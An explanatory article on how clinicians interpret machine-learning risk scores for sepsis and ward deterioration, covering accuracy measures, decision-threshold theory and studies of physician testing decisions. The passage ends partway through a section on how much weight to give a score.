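# How clinicians decide whether to act on a machine-learning risk score, and how their decisions change the model

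## What does a machine-learning risk score tell a clinician?

A risk score is a model's estimate of the chance that a patient will have a specified outcome within a specified time, based on that patient's data. Nurses can calculate some scores by hand. For the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), they give each vital sign, such as pulse, blood pressure or breathing rate, points for how far it is from normal, then add up the points. A machine-learning score instead uses a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of many past patients. It can include laboratory results, medication and the wording of nurses' notes as well as vital signs.

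Hospitals use these scores most often to predict sepsis and deterioration, which means that a patient on an ordinary ward is getting dangerously worse. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, count deterioration as death on the ward or direct transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU) within 24 hours of the score, and note that it happens to up to 5% of hospitalised patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite estimates of 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States, and of a 4% rise in mortality with each hour's delay in treatment. Early warning therefore looks very attractive. In August 2025, Epic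 Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, reported that 731 hospitals were running the second version of its sepsis model.

### From past records to a score

In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe how they built CHARTwatch, a model that predicts patient deterioration on the general internal medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They divided the records of admissions between April 2011 and December 2019 into six-hour windows, each containing the patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. They trimmed extreme values, such as a recorded body temperature of 700 °C. When a measurement was missing, they carried the previous one forward, and they also gave the model the number of hours since the last measurement.

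The CHARTwatch team then gave each stay a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For training, the label was whether the patient died on the ward or was moved to palliative care, the ICU or a small unit for sicker patients. In the finished model, one formula scores each window, and a second converts that score and its change since admission into a risk.

How accurate a risk score appears depends a good deal on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits and checked it against three standard definitions of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits under one definition, 2.0% under another, and 1.2% under the strictest. The same alert could therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another.

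The label can also depend on what clinicians did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same Epic model at four American health systems using the Sepsis-3 definition. Their version requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians sent a body-fluid culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected therefore does not count as a case.

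The time window matters just as much, because "high risk of sepsis" means rather little without one. Wong and colleagues fixed a cut-off for the score at each site and measured how often sepsis followed a score above it. At the University of Michigan, sepsis followed within four hours 2% of the time, within twelve hours 3% of the time, and at any point in the stay 13% of the time. Scores also differ in how much notice clinicians get. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the median gap between the first high-risk alert and the deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, a machine-learning score, and one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index.

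### How the score reaches the ward

Epic's sepsis model calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. Nobody can watch that many scores, so hospitals present them in other forms.

The simplest form of risk score is a colour. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues studied CONCERN, a model that predicts patient deterioration, at two hospitals. CONCERN puts a green, yellow or red circle beside each name on the patient list. Clicking the circle opens a page with the factors behind the colour. Many of these factors are based on nurses' behaviour, such as how often they write notes or take vital signs, because nurses chart differently when a patient worries them.

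When a patient's score passes a cut-off, CHARTwatch sends an alert to the phones of the medical team and the charge nurse. It also shows each patient's risk group in the list doctors use to organise their work. Twice a day, it emails the same groups to the charge nurses, who use them to match more experienced nurses with sicker patients. After an alert, the system sends no more alerts about that patient for 48 hours. This resulted in an average of 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients.

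*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, which forecasts sepsis over the next four hours in the emergency department at Duke University Hospital. A rapid response nurse in another part of the hospital watches the scores as coloured cards, reads the chart of anyone at high risk and telephones the physician in charge. The physician therefore gets a colleague's account of the case, prompted by a score.

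The best form for a risk score depends partly on who receives it. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals where software turns vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. The doctors found the points arbitrary and would have preferred a probability. The nurses cared more about what they should do at each score. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because nurses there mostly receive the alerts and pass them on, while doctors decide how to respond.

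Somebody also has to choose the cut-off. The Toronto clinicians asked for about two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a cut-off that should have made 40% of alerts true. In live use, 27% were true, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* instead uses workload, measured in alarms per 100 patient-days, as a basis for setting the cut-off.

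### One ward in numbers

A hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, illustrates the standard measures. The alert correctly flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 90%.

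Both measures start from what eventually happens to the patient, which nobody on the ward knows yet. A clinician with an alert in hand needs a figure that starts from the alert. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that the outcome follows: 40 of 135, or about 30%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

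where prevalence is the share of all patients who will have the outcome. For the ward this gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30.

So even with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the model is wrong in seven alerts out of ten. The alert is still informative, because 5% of all patients on this ward deteriorate, compared with about 30% of those with an alert and about 1.2% (10 of 865) of those without one. Most alerts are false because well patients vastly outnumber deteriorating ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same model would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

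These numbers are close to real ones. Edelson and colleagues looked at 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, 4.6% of which involved deterioration. At its high-risk cut-off, eCART flagged 12.9% of stays and caught 76.1% of the deteriorations. That gives a positive predictive value of about 27% and a false positive rate of about 10%.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off, but discrimination does not. Researchers usually report discrimination as the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the Yale data, the AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.829 for NEWS and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index. NEWS is a simple points-based score, yet it ranked patients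 better than the Epic index, so machine learning does not guarantee a better ranking.

Most of a model's alerts can be false even when its AUROC is high. Wong and colleagues set the cut-off at each of their four sites to catch 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, 0.92, and 20% of its alerts were true. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were true, probably because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients as among MetroHealth's.

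Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order, but the predictions are then about half the observed frequencies.

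Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, though it is easy to read that way because the scale runs from 0 to 100. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. A score of 30 would be far above the threshold in Michigan but below it at Emory.

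The invented ward counts each patient once, but a clinician sees a stream of scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), evaluated Epic's model both per patient and per score on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. Taking only the peak score from each hospitalisation gave a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts to each true one. Checking the scores hour by hour against the next eight hours gave about 4%, or 24 false alerts to each true one. Counting patients makes the model look better, so a reader should check which method a published figure uses.

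### Diagnosis, forecast and recommendation

A computer might show a clinician a diagnosis (this patient has pneumonia), a forecast (this patient will probably need intensive care by tomorrow) or a recommended treatment (start antibiotics). In *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a reporting standard, a diagnostic model estimates the chance that a condition is present now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that an event will occur within a set period. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, distinguishes "assistive" rules, which give a probability and leave the decision to the clinician, from "directive" rules, which recommend a test or treatment.

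A single screen can show both a patient's current status and a prediction. On Sepsis Watch, a black card means that the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and a red card means a high risk of meeting them soon. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps ensure that the team orders and completes the standard set of sepsis treatments. Even the diagnosis of sepsis is less definite than diagnoses in much of medicine. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) call sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single test should confirm or rule out.

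A clinician can usually do something to check a diagnosis on the spot. A radiologist who doubts the computer's reading of a scan can look at the scan again. A forecast gives the clinician much less to examine, because the outcome has not happened yet. Schwartz and colleagues point out that clinicians using deterioration models have to trust the prediction even when the patient shows no objective signs of the outcome. A Duke nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that physicians did not want to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, whereas "we're trying to catch it before it's unstable".

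A clinician can learn little about a risk score's accuracy from one patient's outcome. If the clinician treats the patient and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked, and the clinician can't tell which. If the clinician does nothing and the patient stays well, the score may still have been accurate, since seven in ten patients with a perfectly calibrated risk of 30% will stay well. Judging the score requires outcomes from a large number of patients.

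A risk score also doesn't determine what to do, because it estimates how likely a patient is to die but not how much a treatment would help. In Toronto, a patient's first high-risk prediction alerts the medical team and adds the patient to a daily email to the palliative care team, who ask the patient's doctor whether a consultation would help. The same score can lead to more aggressive treatment for one patient and to a conversation about the end of life for another.

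The clinician still has to judge whether to believe the score for this patient and how much acting on it could harm the patient if it is wrong. An extra set of vital signs takes a few minutes and may interrupt the patient's sleep, while a course of antibiotics or a transfer to intensive care can do real harm to someone who did not need it. A 30% risk may therefore be enough to justify checking vital signs but not starting antibiotics or transferring the patient. This depends on each action's threshold probability, the risk above which acting should do more good than harm.

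The hospital also records the clinician's decision. If treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, the record shows worrying measurements followed by a good outcome. Developers who retrain the model on that record will be training it partly on the effects of its own alerts.

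## How high must the risk be before acting is worth its cost to the patient?

Suppose a patient has a 15% risk of deteriorating and the clinician has no reason to doubt the figure. Whether that risk is high enough to act on depends on the action the clinician is considering. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a formula for the lowest risk that justifies acting. The result depends only on how much the action helps a patient who needs it and how much it harms a patient who does not.

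### The treatment threshold

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published the formula in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It starts with a patient who may or may not have a disease and a physician who can treat or not treat. That makes four possible results, and each gets a utility, a number for how good the result is for the patient:

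- U1: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment
- U2: the patient does not have the disease and gets the treatment
- U3: the patient has the disease and gets no treatment
- U4: the patient does not have the disease and gets no treatment

If p is the probability of disease, then treating many such patients gives an average result of pU1 + (1 − p)U2. Leaving them untreated gives pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Treating is the better choice when the first average is larger than the second, which rearranges to

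p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2).

Pauker and Kassirer called U1 − U3 the benefit, B. It is what treatment gains for someone who has the disease. They called U4 − U2 the harm, H, which is the cost to a patient who did not need the treatment. The condition is now pB > (1 − p)H, and solving it for p gives

p > H ÷ (B + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. At the threshold, treating and not treating are equally good. Only the ratio of B to H matters, because doubling both doesn't change the threshold. A clinician can therefore set the threshold without a unit of benefit, by judging how many times worse it is to miss a patient who needs treatment than to treat one who doesn't. The clinician can also start from a patient's risk and work out what ratio would justify acting. At a risk of 15%, acting is worthwhile if B is more than 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7, times H.

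Applying the formula to a deterioration score means replacing "has the disease" with "will deteriorate". This relies on a strong, unstated assumption that the action would help every patient who is going to deteriorate.

The ratios of B to H in these examples are invented. A bedside review disturbs the patient's sleep for a few minutes. If B is 49 times H, the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Antibiotics have side effects, so their ratio is lower, at 9 to 1, and their threshold is 10%. Transfer to intensive care exposes the patient to more procedures and disruption, so its ratio is 3 to 1 and its threshold is 25%. A hazardous procedure that harms a patient who did not need it as much as it helps one who did has a ratio of 1 to 1 and a threshold of 50%.

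The patient with a 15% risk should get the review and the antibiotics, but not the transfer or the procedure. These decisions are consistent because each action has its own threshold. The thresholds depend on the ratios, however. If the harm of a needless transfer were twice as large, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1 to 3 to 2, and the threshold would rise from 25% to 40%. A patient with a 30% risk would then stay on the ward instead of going to intensive care.

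A low threshold also means accepting many false alerts. At a risk of 2%, staff review 49 patients who will stay well for each one who will deteriorate, and by these ratios the benefits of review equal its harms. The right share of false alerts depends on how staff respond to an alert.

### Testing before treating

Clinicians can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option, which replaces the single treatment threshold with two. If the risk is below the lower, "testing" threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper, "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Between the two, the physician should test, and treat only if the result is positive.

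Both thresholds come from the same kind of comparison. Let S be the test's sensitivity, F its false positive rate and C its cost to the patient, in the same units as B and H. Compared with doing nothing, testing gains S × B for a patient with the disease, loses F × H for a patient without it, and costs C either way. These balance at

testing threshold = (F × H + C) ÷ (S × B + F × H).

Compared with treating at once, testing spares most healthy patients a needless treatment but misses some ill ones. That balances at

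test-treatment threshold = ((1 − F) × H − C) ÷ ((1 − S) × B + (1 − F) × H).

In the antibiotics example, B is 9 and H is 1. If an invented test has 90% sensitivity, a 20% false positive rate and a harm to the patient of 0.1, testing is the best choice for risks between 3.6% and 41%. The patient with a 15% risk should now have the test first, although 15% was enough for antibiotics when no test was available. If the test's harm is 0.5, the range for testing narrows to between 8.4% and 17.6%. At about 0.63 the range disappears, leaving only the original threshold of 10%.

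Waiting for a result is part of C. In sepsis, where each hour's delay may cost lives, a slow test can be worse than no test. (Delay mostly hurts patients who are ill, so a more careful version would let C rise with the risk.)

An alert is also a test in this sense, and it does the patient almost no harm. For antibiotics, the invented ward's alert (80% sensitivity, 10% false positive rate) has thresholds of 1.4% and 33%. The ward's average risk of 5% lies between them, so it makes sense to give antibiotics only to the patients the alert flags. For the hazardous procedure, the testing threshold is 11%, which is above the ward's average risk, so the alert alone doesn't justify the procedure for anyone on this ward.

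### Counting the net benefit over a ward

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs a figure for the whole ward. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed one in decision curve analysis, a method that compares acting on the model with treating everyone and with treating no one. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, give the formula. With n patients and a threshold probability t,

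net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t).

The last term, t ÷ (1 − t), is the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative. At the threshold it equals H ÷ B, so a false positive counts against the model in proportion to the harm it does. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

Among 1,000 patients, the ward's alert flags 40 who will deteriorate and 95 who will not. At the 10% threshold for antibiotics, each false alert counts for one ninth of a true one, so the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9, or about 0.029. Giving antibiotics to all 135 flagged patients therefore does as much good as giving them to 29 patients who need them and to nobody else. At the 25% threshold for intensive care, a false alert counts for a third of a true one, and the net benefit drops to about 0.008. At a 50% threshold, a false alert counts as much as a true one, and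 the net benefit is −0.055. The alert is therefore useful for deciding on antibiotics but harmful for a decision with a 50% threshold, although its AUROC is the same in both cases.

Now suppose the hospital raises the cut-off, so that the alert flags only 20 of the patients who will deteriorate and 15 of those who will not.

| Action | Threshold | Act on everyone | Act on the original alert | Act on the stricter alert |
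|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside review | 2% | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Antibiotics | 10% | −0.056 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| Intensive care | 25% | −0.267 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Hazardous procedure | 50% | −0.900 | −0.055 | 0.005 |

The original alert is better for reviews and antibiotics, and the stricter one is better for intensive care and the procedure. The difference comes from the 100 patients whom only the original alert flags. Twenty of them will deteriorate, and a 20% risk is high enough to justify antibiotics but too low to justify intensive care.

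This also shows why a hospital should not simply compare an alert's positive predictive value with the threshold. The original alert's positive predictive value is about 30%, above the 25% needed for intensive care, but that is an average over 35 patients with a risk of 57% and 100 with a risk of 20%. Transferring all 135 would mean moving 100 patients whose risk is too low to justify it.

A full decision curve analysis uses each threshold as the cut-off for predicted risk. At a threshold of 25%, the analyst selects every patient with a predicted risk of at least 25%, then repeats this at other thresholds and plots the results as a curve. Acting on a well-calibrated model in this way does no worse than treating no one, because every patient it selects has a risk at or above the threshold, but acting on a poorly calibrated model can do worse. Scores that are not probabilities, such as Epic's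 sepsis score, need converting to probabilities before a clinician can compare them with a threshold.

People disagree about who should read these curves. Tsalatsanis and colleagues describe one view, that researchers should use the curve to decide whether the model is good enough and then give clinicians a yes or no. They propose instead that each clinician find their own threshold and look up the best strategy there. The second approach seems more useful when the best strategy changes across the range of reasonable thresholds, as it does in the table, but it is demanding for a doctor in the middle of a shift.

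A practical compromise is to let the alert trigger only the least burdensome action. If it just sends a nurse or doctor to the bedside, a low cut-off is right, and the clinician can decide on antibiotics or a transfer after seeing the patient. The low cut-off becomes a problem when staff treat the alert itself as a reason for those later steps.

### Patients' values and the effect of treatment

Patients differ in how they weigh the benefit of the same action against its harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues work through a case in which this difference is large. Doctors must decide whether patients who have taken an anticoagulant for several months after a blood clot in a vein or lung should keep taking it. The drug prevents clots but also causes bleeding.

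This is a decision about a forecast, and the 1975 formula fits it badly. The outcome that defines the illness, another clot, is also the outcome that determines the benefit of treatment, so the calculation counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the underlying tendency to clot as certain and looking for a threshold in the risk of another clot. If M is that risk without treatment and the drug prevents a fraction R of clots, then treating prevents R × M clots per patient. If the drug causes harm h, in the same units, treatment is worthwhile when R × M > h, or

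M > h ÷ R.

They took their numbers from a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. Another clot occurred in 42 of 594 patients on placebo (7.1%) and 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%), a relative reduction of about 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth giving when a patient's risk of another clot without it is above 0.048 ÷ 0.812, or 5.9%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Two patients with the same 3% risk could therefore rightly make opposite decisions about the same drug. An alert fixed at 5.9% would not fire for either of them, including the one who would want the drug.

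The second formula also addresses the assumption hidden in the first, because dividing by R makes the threshold depend on how well the treatment works. Suppose an action on a ward does 2% as much harm as a deterioration. If it prevents 20% of deteriorations, the threshold is 10%. If it prevents 5%, the threshold is 40%. If it prevents only 1%, the threshold is 200%, so no risk is high enough to justify acting. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) similarly extends the Pauker–Kassirer threshold to allow for treatments that sometimes fail.

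A high risk does not mean that treatment will help. Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that a drug prevents the same fraction of events at every level of risk, so the patients at highest risk gain the most. That assumption may be reasonable for clots, but it is much less safe for deterioration, where some of the patients with the highest scores are dying of something nobody can reverse. If treatment would lower one patient's risk from 20% to 14% and another's from 60% to 57%, the second patient would gain half as much despite having three times the risk. A hospital that treated patients in order of risk, starting with the highest, would still treat the second patient first.

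The risk score can supply M, but only if it estimates the risk without treatment, which is difficult when most of the patients in the records were receiving care. It does not supply R. The rivaroxaban trial could estimate R because it assigned patients to the drug at random.

### Regret over a missed case

Benefit and harm are hard to measure even when good trials exist. Most treatments have several benefits and several harms, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The standard interviews for measuring how people value their health are slow and can give biased answers, according to Tsalatsanis and colleagues. Guideline panels often publish a threshold anyway. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that many guidelines classify a 30% risk of another clot within five years as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, without making clear how these figures were calculated.

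Tsalatsanis and colleagues suggest asking physicians about regret instead. The physician marks two scales from 0 to 100, one for the regret of failing to give a treatment the patient needed and one for the regret of giving a treatment the patient did not need. Suppose the answers are 60 and 30. Missing the treatment is then twice as bad, and the threshold is 30 ÷ (60 + 30), or 33%. A physician who would feel no regret at all over needless treatment has a threshold of zero. (Tsalatsanis and colleagues give 100% for this case, which seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives 0%.)

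The formula and the mathematics of net benefit are the same as before, but the numbers now come from how much the doctor would regret each mistake. A doctor who once sent home a patient with sepsis may rate a missed case at 90 and a needless course of antibiotics at 5, which gives a threshold of about 5%. Published evidence on benefits and harms might put the threshold at 10%. The doctor isn't necessarily wrong, because regret may reflect things the trials left out. But it may also reflect fear of blame, which is a harm to the doctor and not to the patient.

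Regret has become the most popular alternative to Pauker and Kassirer's approach. *Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 articles on thresholds that do not rest on expected utility alone. Of the 68 that named a theory, 24 used or discussed regret. Few people have directly tested how doctors choose, and popularity among theorists is weak evidence of it.

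### An experiment with 41 physicians

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, an online survey with six short cases. Three cases concerned pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that most doctors have treated, and three concerned the risk that acute myeloid leukaemia would come back. Only 16 of the 41 had experience with this leukaemia, a blood cancer. For each disease, the ratio of benefit to harm was low in one case, middling in another and high in the third, and a lower ratio meant a higher threshold for treating. The probability of pulmonary embolism was 50% in all three of its cases.

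The researchers gave the physicians the published benefits and harms and told them the probability above which they should treat, so a physician who ignored the threshold could not have done so because of a miscalculation. The physicians then rated their regret on two scales like those above and said whether they would treat.

Djulbegovic and colleagues compared three accounts of the choices. Under expected utility, the threshold comes from the published benefits and harms. Under regret theory, it comes from the physician's own ratings. The third account, dual-process theory, holds that people combine slow calculation with fast intuition. It starts from the expected-utility threshold T and adjusts it:

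threshold = T × [1 + γ ÷ (2(1 − γ)) × (H1 ÷ H2) × (1 − B1 ÷ H1)].

Here B1 is the physician's regret over a missed treatment, H1 is the regret over a needless one, H2 is the published harm, and γ runs from 0 for pure calculation towards 1 for pure intuition. If the physician would regret a missed treatment more than a needless one, the last bracket is negative and the threshold drops.

The table gives the share of physicians who would treat in each case and the share whose choice matched each theory.

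| Case | Would treat | Matched expected utility | Matched regret | Matched dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, middling threshold | 98% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Embolism, high threshold | 39% | 39% | 76% | 73% |
| Embolism, low threshold | 100% | 100% | 90% | 73% |
| Leukaemia, middling threshold | 66% | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 20% | 20% | 61% | 98% |
| Leukaemia, low threshold | 88% | 88% | 56% | 80% |

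Physicians respond to the balance of benefit and harm. When the threshold rose, far fewer chose to treat, although the chance of an embolism stayed at 50%. This supports the basic idea of a threshold, at least in written cases.

The first two columns of percentages are identical, so treating was the right choice under expected utility in all six cases. Most physicians still refused to treat in the two cases with the greatest relative harm. The regret ratings help explain why. The median physician rated a missed treatment about three times as bad as a needless one in the middling embolism case, but only half as bad in the high-threshold leukaemia case. So when a treatment is dangerous enough, regret may push doctors away from it, because they fear causing harm more than failing to prevent it.

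Across all the cases, the dual-process account fitted the choices best. The odds that a choice matched it were 2.61 times the odds for expected utility and 1.75 times the odds for regret. (The paper prints these two ratios the other way round, but the confidence intervals beside them fit only this order.) The odds for regret were 1.49 times those for expected utility, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

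This is fairly weak evidence for dual-process theory in particular. The best-fitting theory changes from row to row, and most of the dual-process advantage comes from the high-threshold cases. Both winning theories also used each physician's own ratings, which expected utility did not. A physician who already meant to withhold treatment might well have rated the regret to fit that decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that the sample was too small to settle which theory is best in each case.

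### Do doctors put the threshold in the wrong place, or misjudge the risk?

The experiment gave physicians the risk, or enough information to judge it. On a real ward they have to estimate it themselves, so a poor decision can come from a bad threshold or a bad estimate. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, tried to separate the two by studying who gets tested for a heart attack.

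A heart attack here means a new blockage in one of the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into those arteries to look for a blockage and can open any they find with a small metal tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it is made to work harder. Catheterisation can damage an artery or the kidneys, or cause a stroke, so doctors have good reason not to use it on everyone with chest pain.

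Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or open-heart surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using 16,405 characteristics of each patient that were available at the start of the visit. They then examined its predictions for patients left out of the training data.

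*A Machine Learning Approach to Low-Value Health Care* (2019), an earlier draft of the paper, defines the expected benefit of a test as the chance of a positive result times the average effect of treatment, plus the covariance between the two. If the patients most likely to test positive gain least from treatment, the covariance is negative, and a high risk can be a poor guide to whom to test. To keep the covariance near zero, the researchers excluded people aged 80 or over, people in nursing homes or hospices, and people with conditions such as advanced cancer or dementia. That is sensible for the study, but a hospital using a risk score on a ward can't leave those patients out.

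Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved overall, which looked reasonable, but the figure was about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. If a year of life is worth $150,000, 62% of the tests were not worth doing. The overall average combines these tests with the worthwhile ones, just as the invented ward's 30% included 100 patients at 20%.

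Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Even in the highest-risk group, they tested only 38%.

One objection is that doctors may have left these patients untested because they could tell that nothing was wrong. Doctors have information the model lacks, such as how pale the patient is, what the patient says, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Nobody can check directly whether the doctors were right, because the hospital has no test results for untested patients.

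Mullainathan and Obermeyer take the objection seriously, and their own data partly support it. Taken at face value, the model implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would produce 2,738 positive results, an implausible figure about ten times the number doctors found in the same sample. When the researchers added ECG tracings for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. A hospital that tested everyone the model flagged would test far too many people.

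They therefore counted heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths among the untested patients over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules suggest considering a test when the risk of such events reaches 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk tenth and 6.8% in the next-highest. The cut-offs for these tenths came from tested patients, so the two groups held only 0.15% and 0.75% of untested patients. Still, if doctors had seen something reassuring in these patients, they should have done much better.

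Doctors might also have recognised the risk but judged the patients too frail for treatment. Even then, they would normally have ordered an ECG and a troponin test, a simple blood test for heart damage. So the researchers looked only at high-risk untested patients who had not had an ECG, and found that 4.3% had one of these events. The rate was 6.6% among those who had not had a troponin test, and 7.5% among all untested patients in the same risk group. Some of the doctors' restraint was evidently justified, but in many cases they do not seem to have suspected a heart problem.

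The last check compares patients who arrived on emergency department shifts with high and low testing rates, which differ for reasons that have little to do with who comes in. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to the average patient's health, but for the highest-risk fifth, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a third.

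The direction of that result is persuasive, but its size is hard to believe. In one example from the paper, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of high-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts 16.8%. If about three more tests per 100 patients prevented 2.6 deaths, nearly every extra test saved a life. Another estimate in the paper implies a wider gap in testing between shifts, which would mean fewer deaths prevented per extra test. Staff who test more may also be more careful in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped lower-risk patients too, and those patients did no better on high-testing shifts. This is some evidence against that explanation, although extra care may matter most for the sickest patients.

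They found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. Of the tests doctors carried out, 53% were not worth doing, and the worthwhile tests they missed equalled at least 18% of the number they did. The evidence that doctors under-test is much stronger than the evidence for how much they do so. In the single hospital, estimates of the missed tests range from 16% to nearly 100% of the current number, depending on which patients the researchers assume would benefit.

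When doctors test too many low-risk patients and also miss high-risk ones, this suggests that they misjudge the risk. If they judged it correctly but set the threshold for testing too low, perhaps because hospitals earn money from tests, they would test too many low-risk patients but would not miss high-risk ones. If they do misjudge the risk, paying them to test less would reduce needless tests but also increase missed heart attacks.

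The researchers also looked at doctors' apparent errors. A simple model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors would test, while the best model of actual risk in the same series used 224. Doctors weighed the 49 variables fairly well but appeared to neglect the rest, and they gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A risk score could correct for this, since a computer can easily use all 224 variables, but the doctor also has information from the ECG and from seeing the patient.

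## How far should a clinician believe the score for this patient?

A clinician who has examined a patient usually has a rough idea of the risk before looking at the score. If the score is much higher or lower, the clinician can ignore it, adopt it or settle somewhere in between. The weight on the score expresses this choice as a number from 0 to 1. If the score gives a risk of s, the clinician's own estimate is q and the weight is w, the working risk is

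ws + (1 − w)q.

A weight of 0 leaves the clinician's estimate as it was, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the score.

### The weight each action needs

An action is worth taking once the working risk reaches its threshold probability, t. If the score is higher than the clinician's estimate, setting the working risk equal to t and solving for w gives the smallest weight that justifies acting:

w = (t − q) ÷ (s − q).

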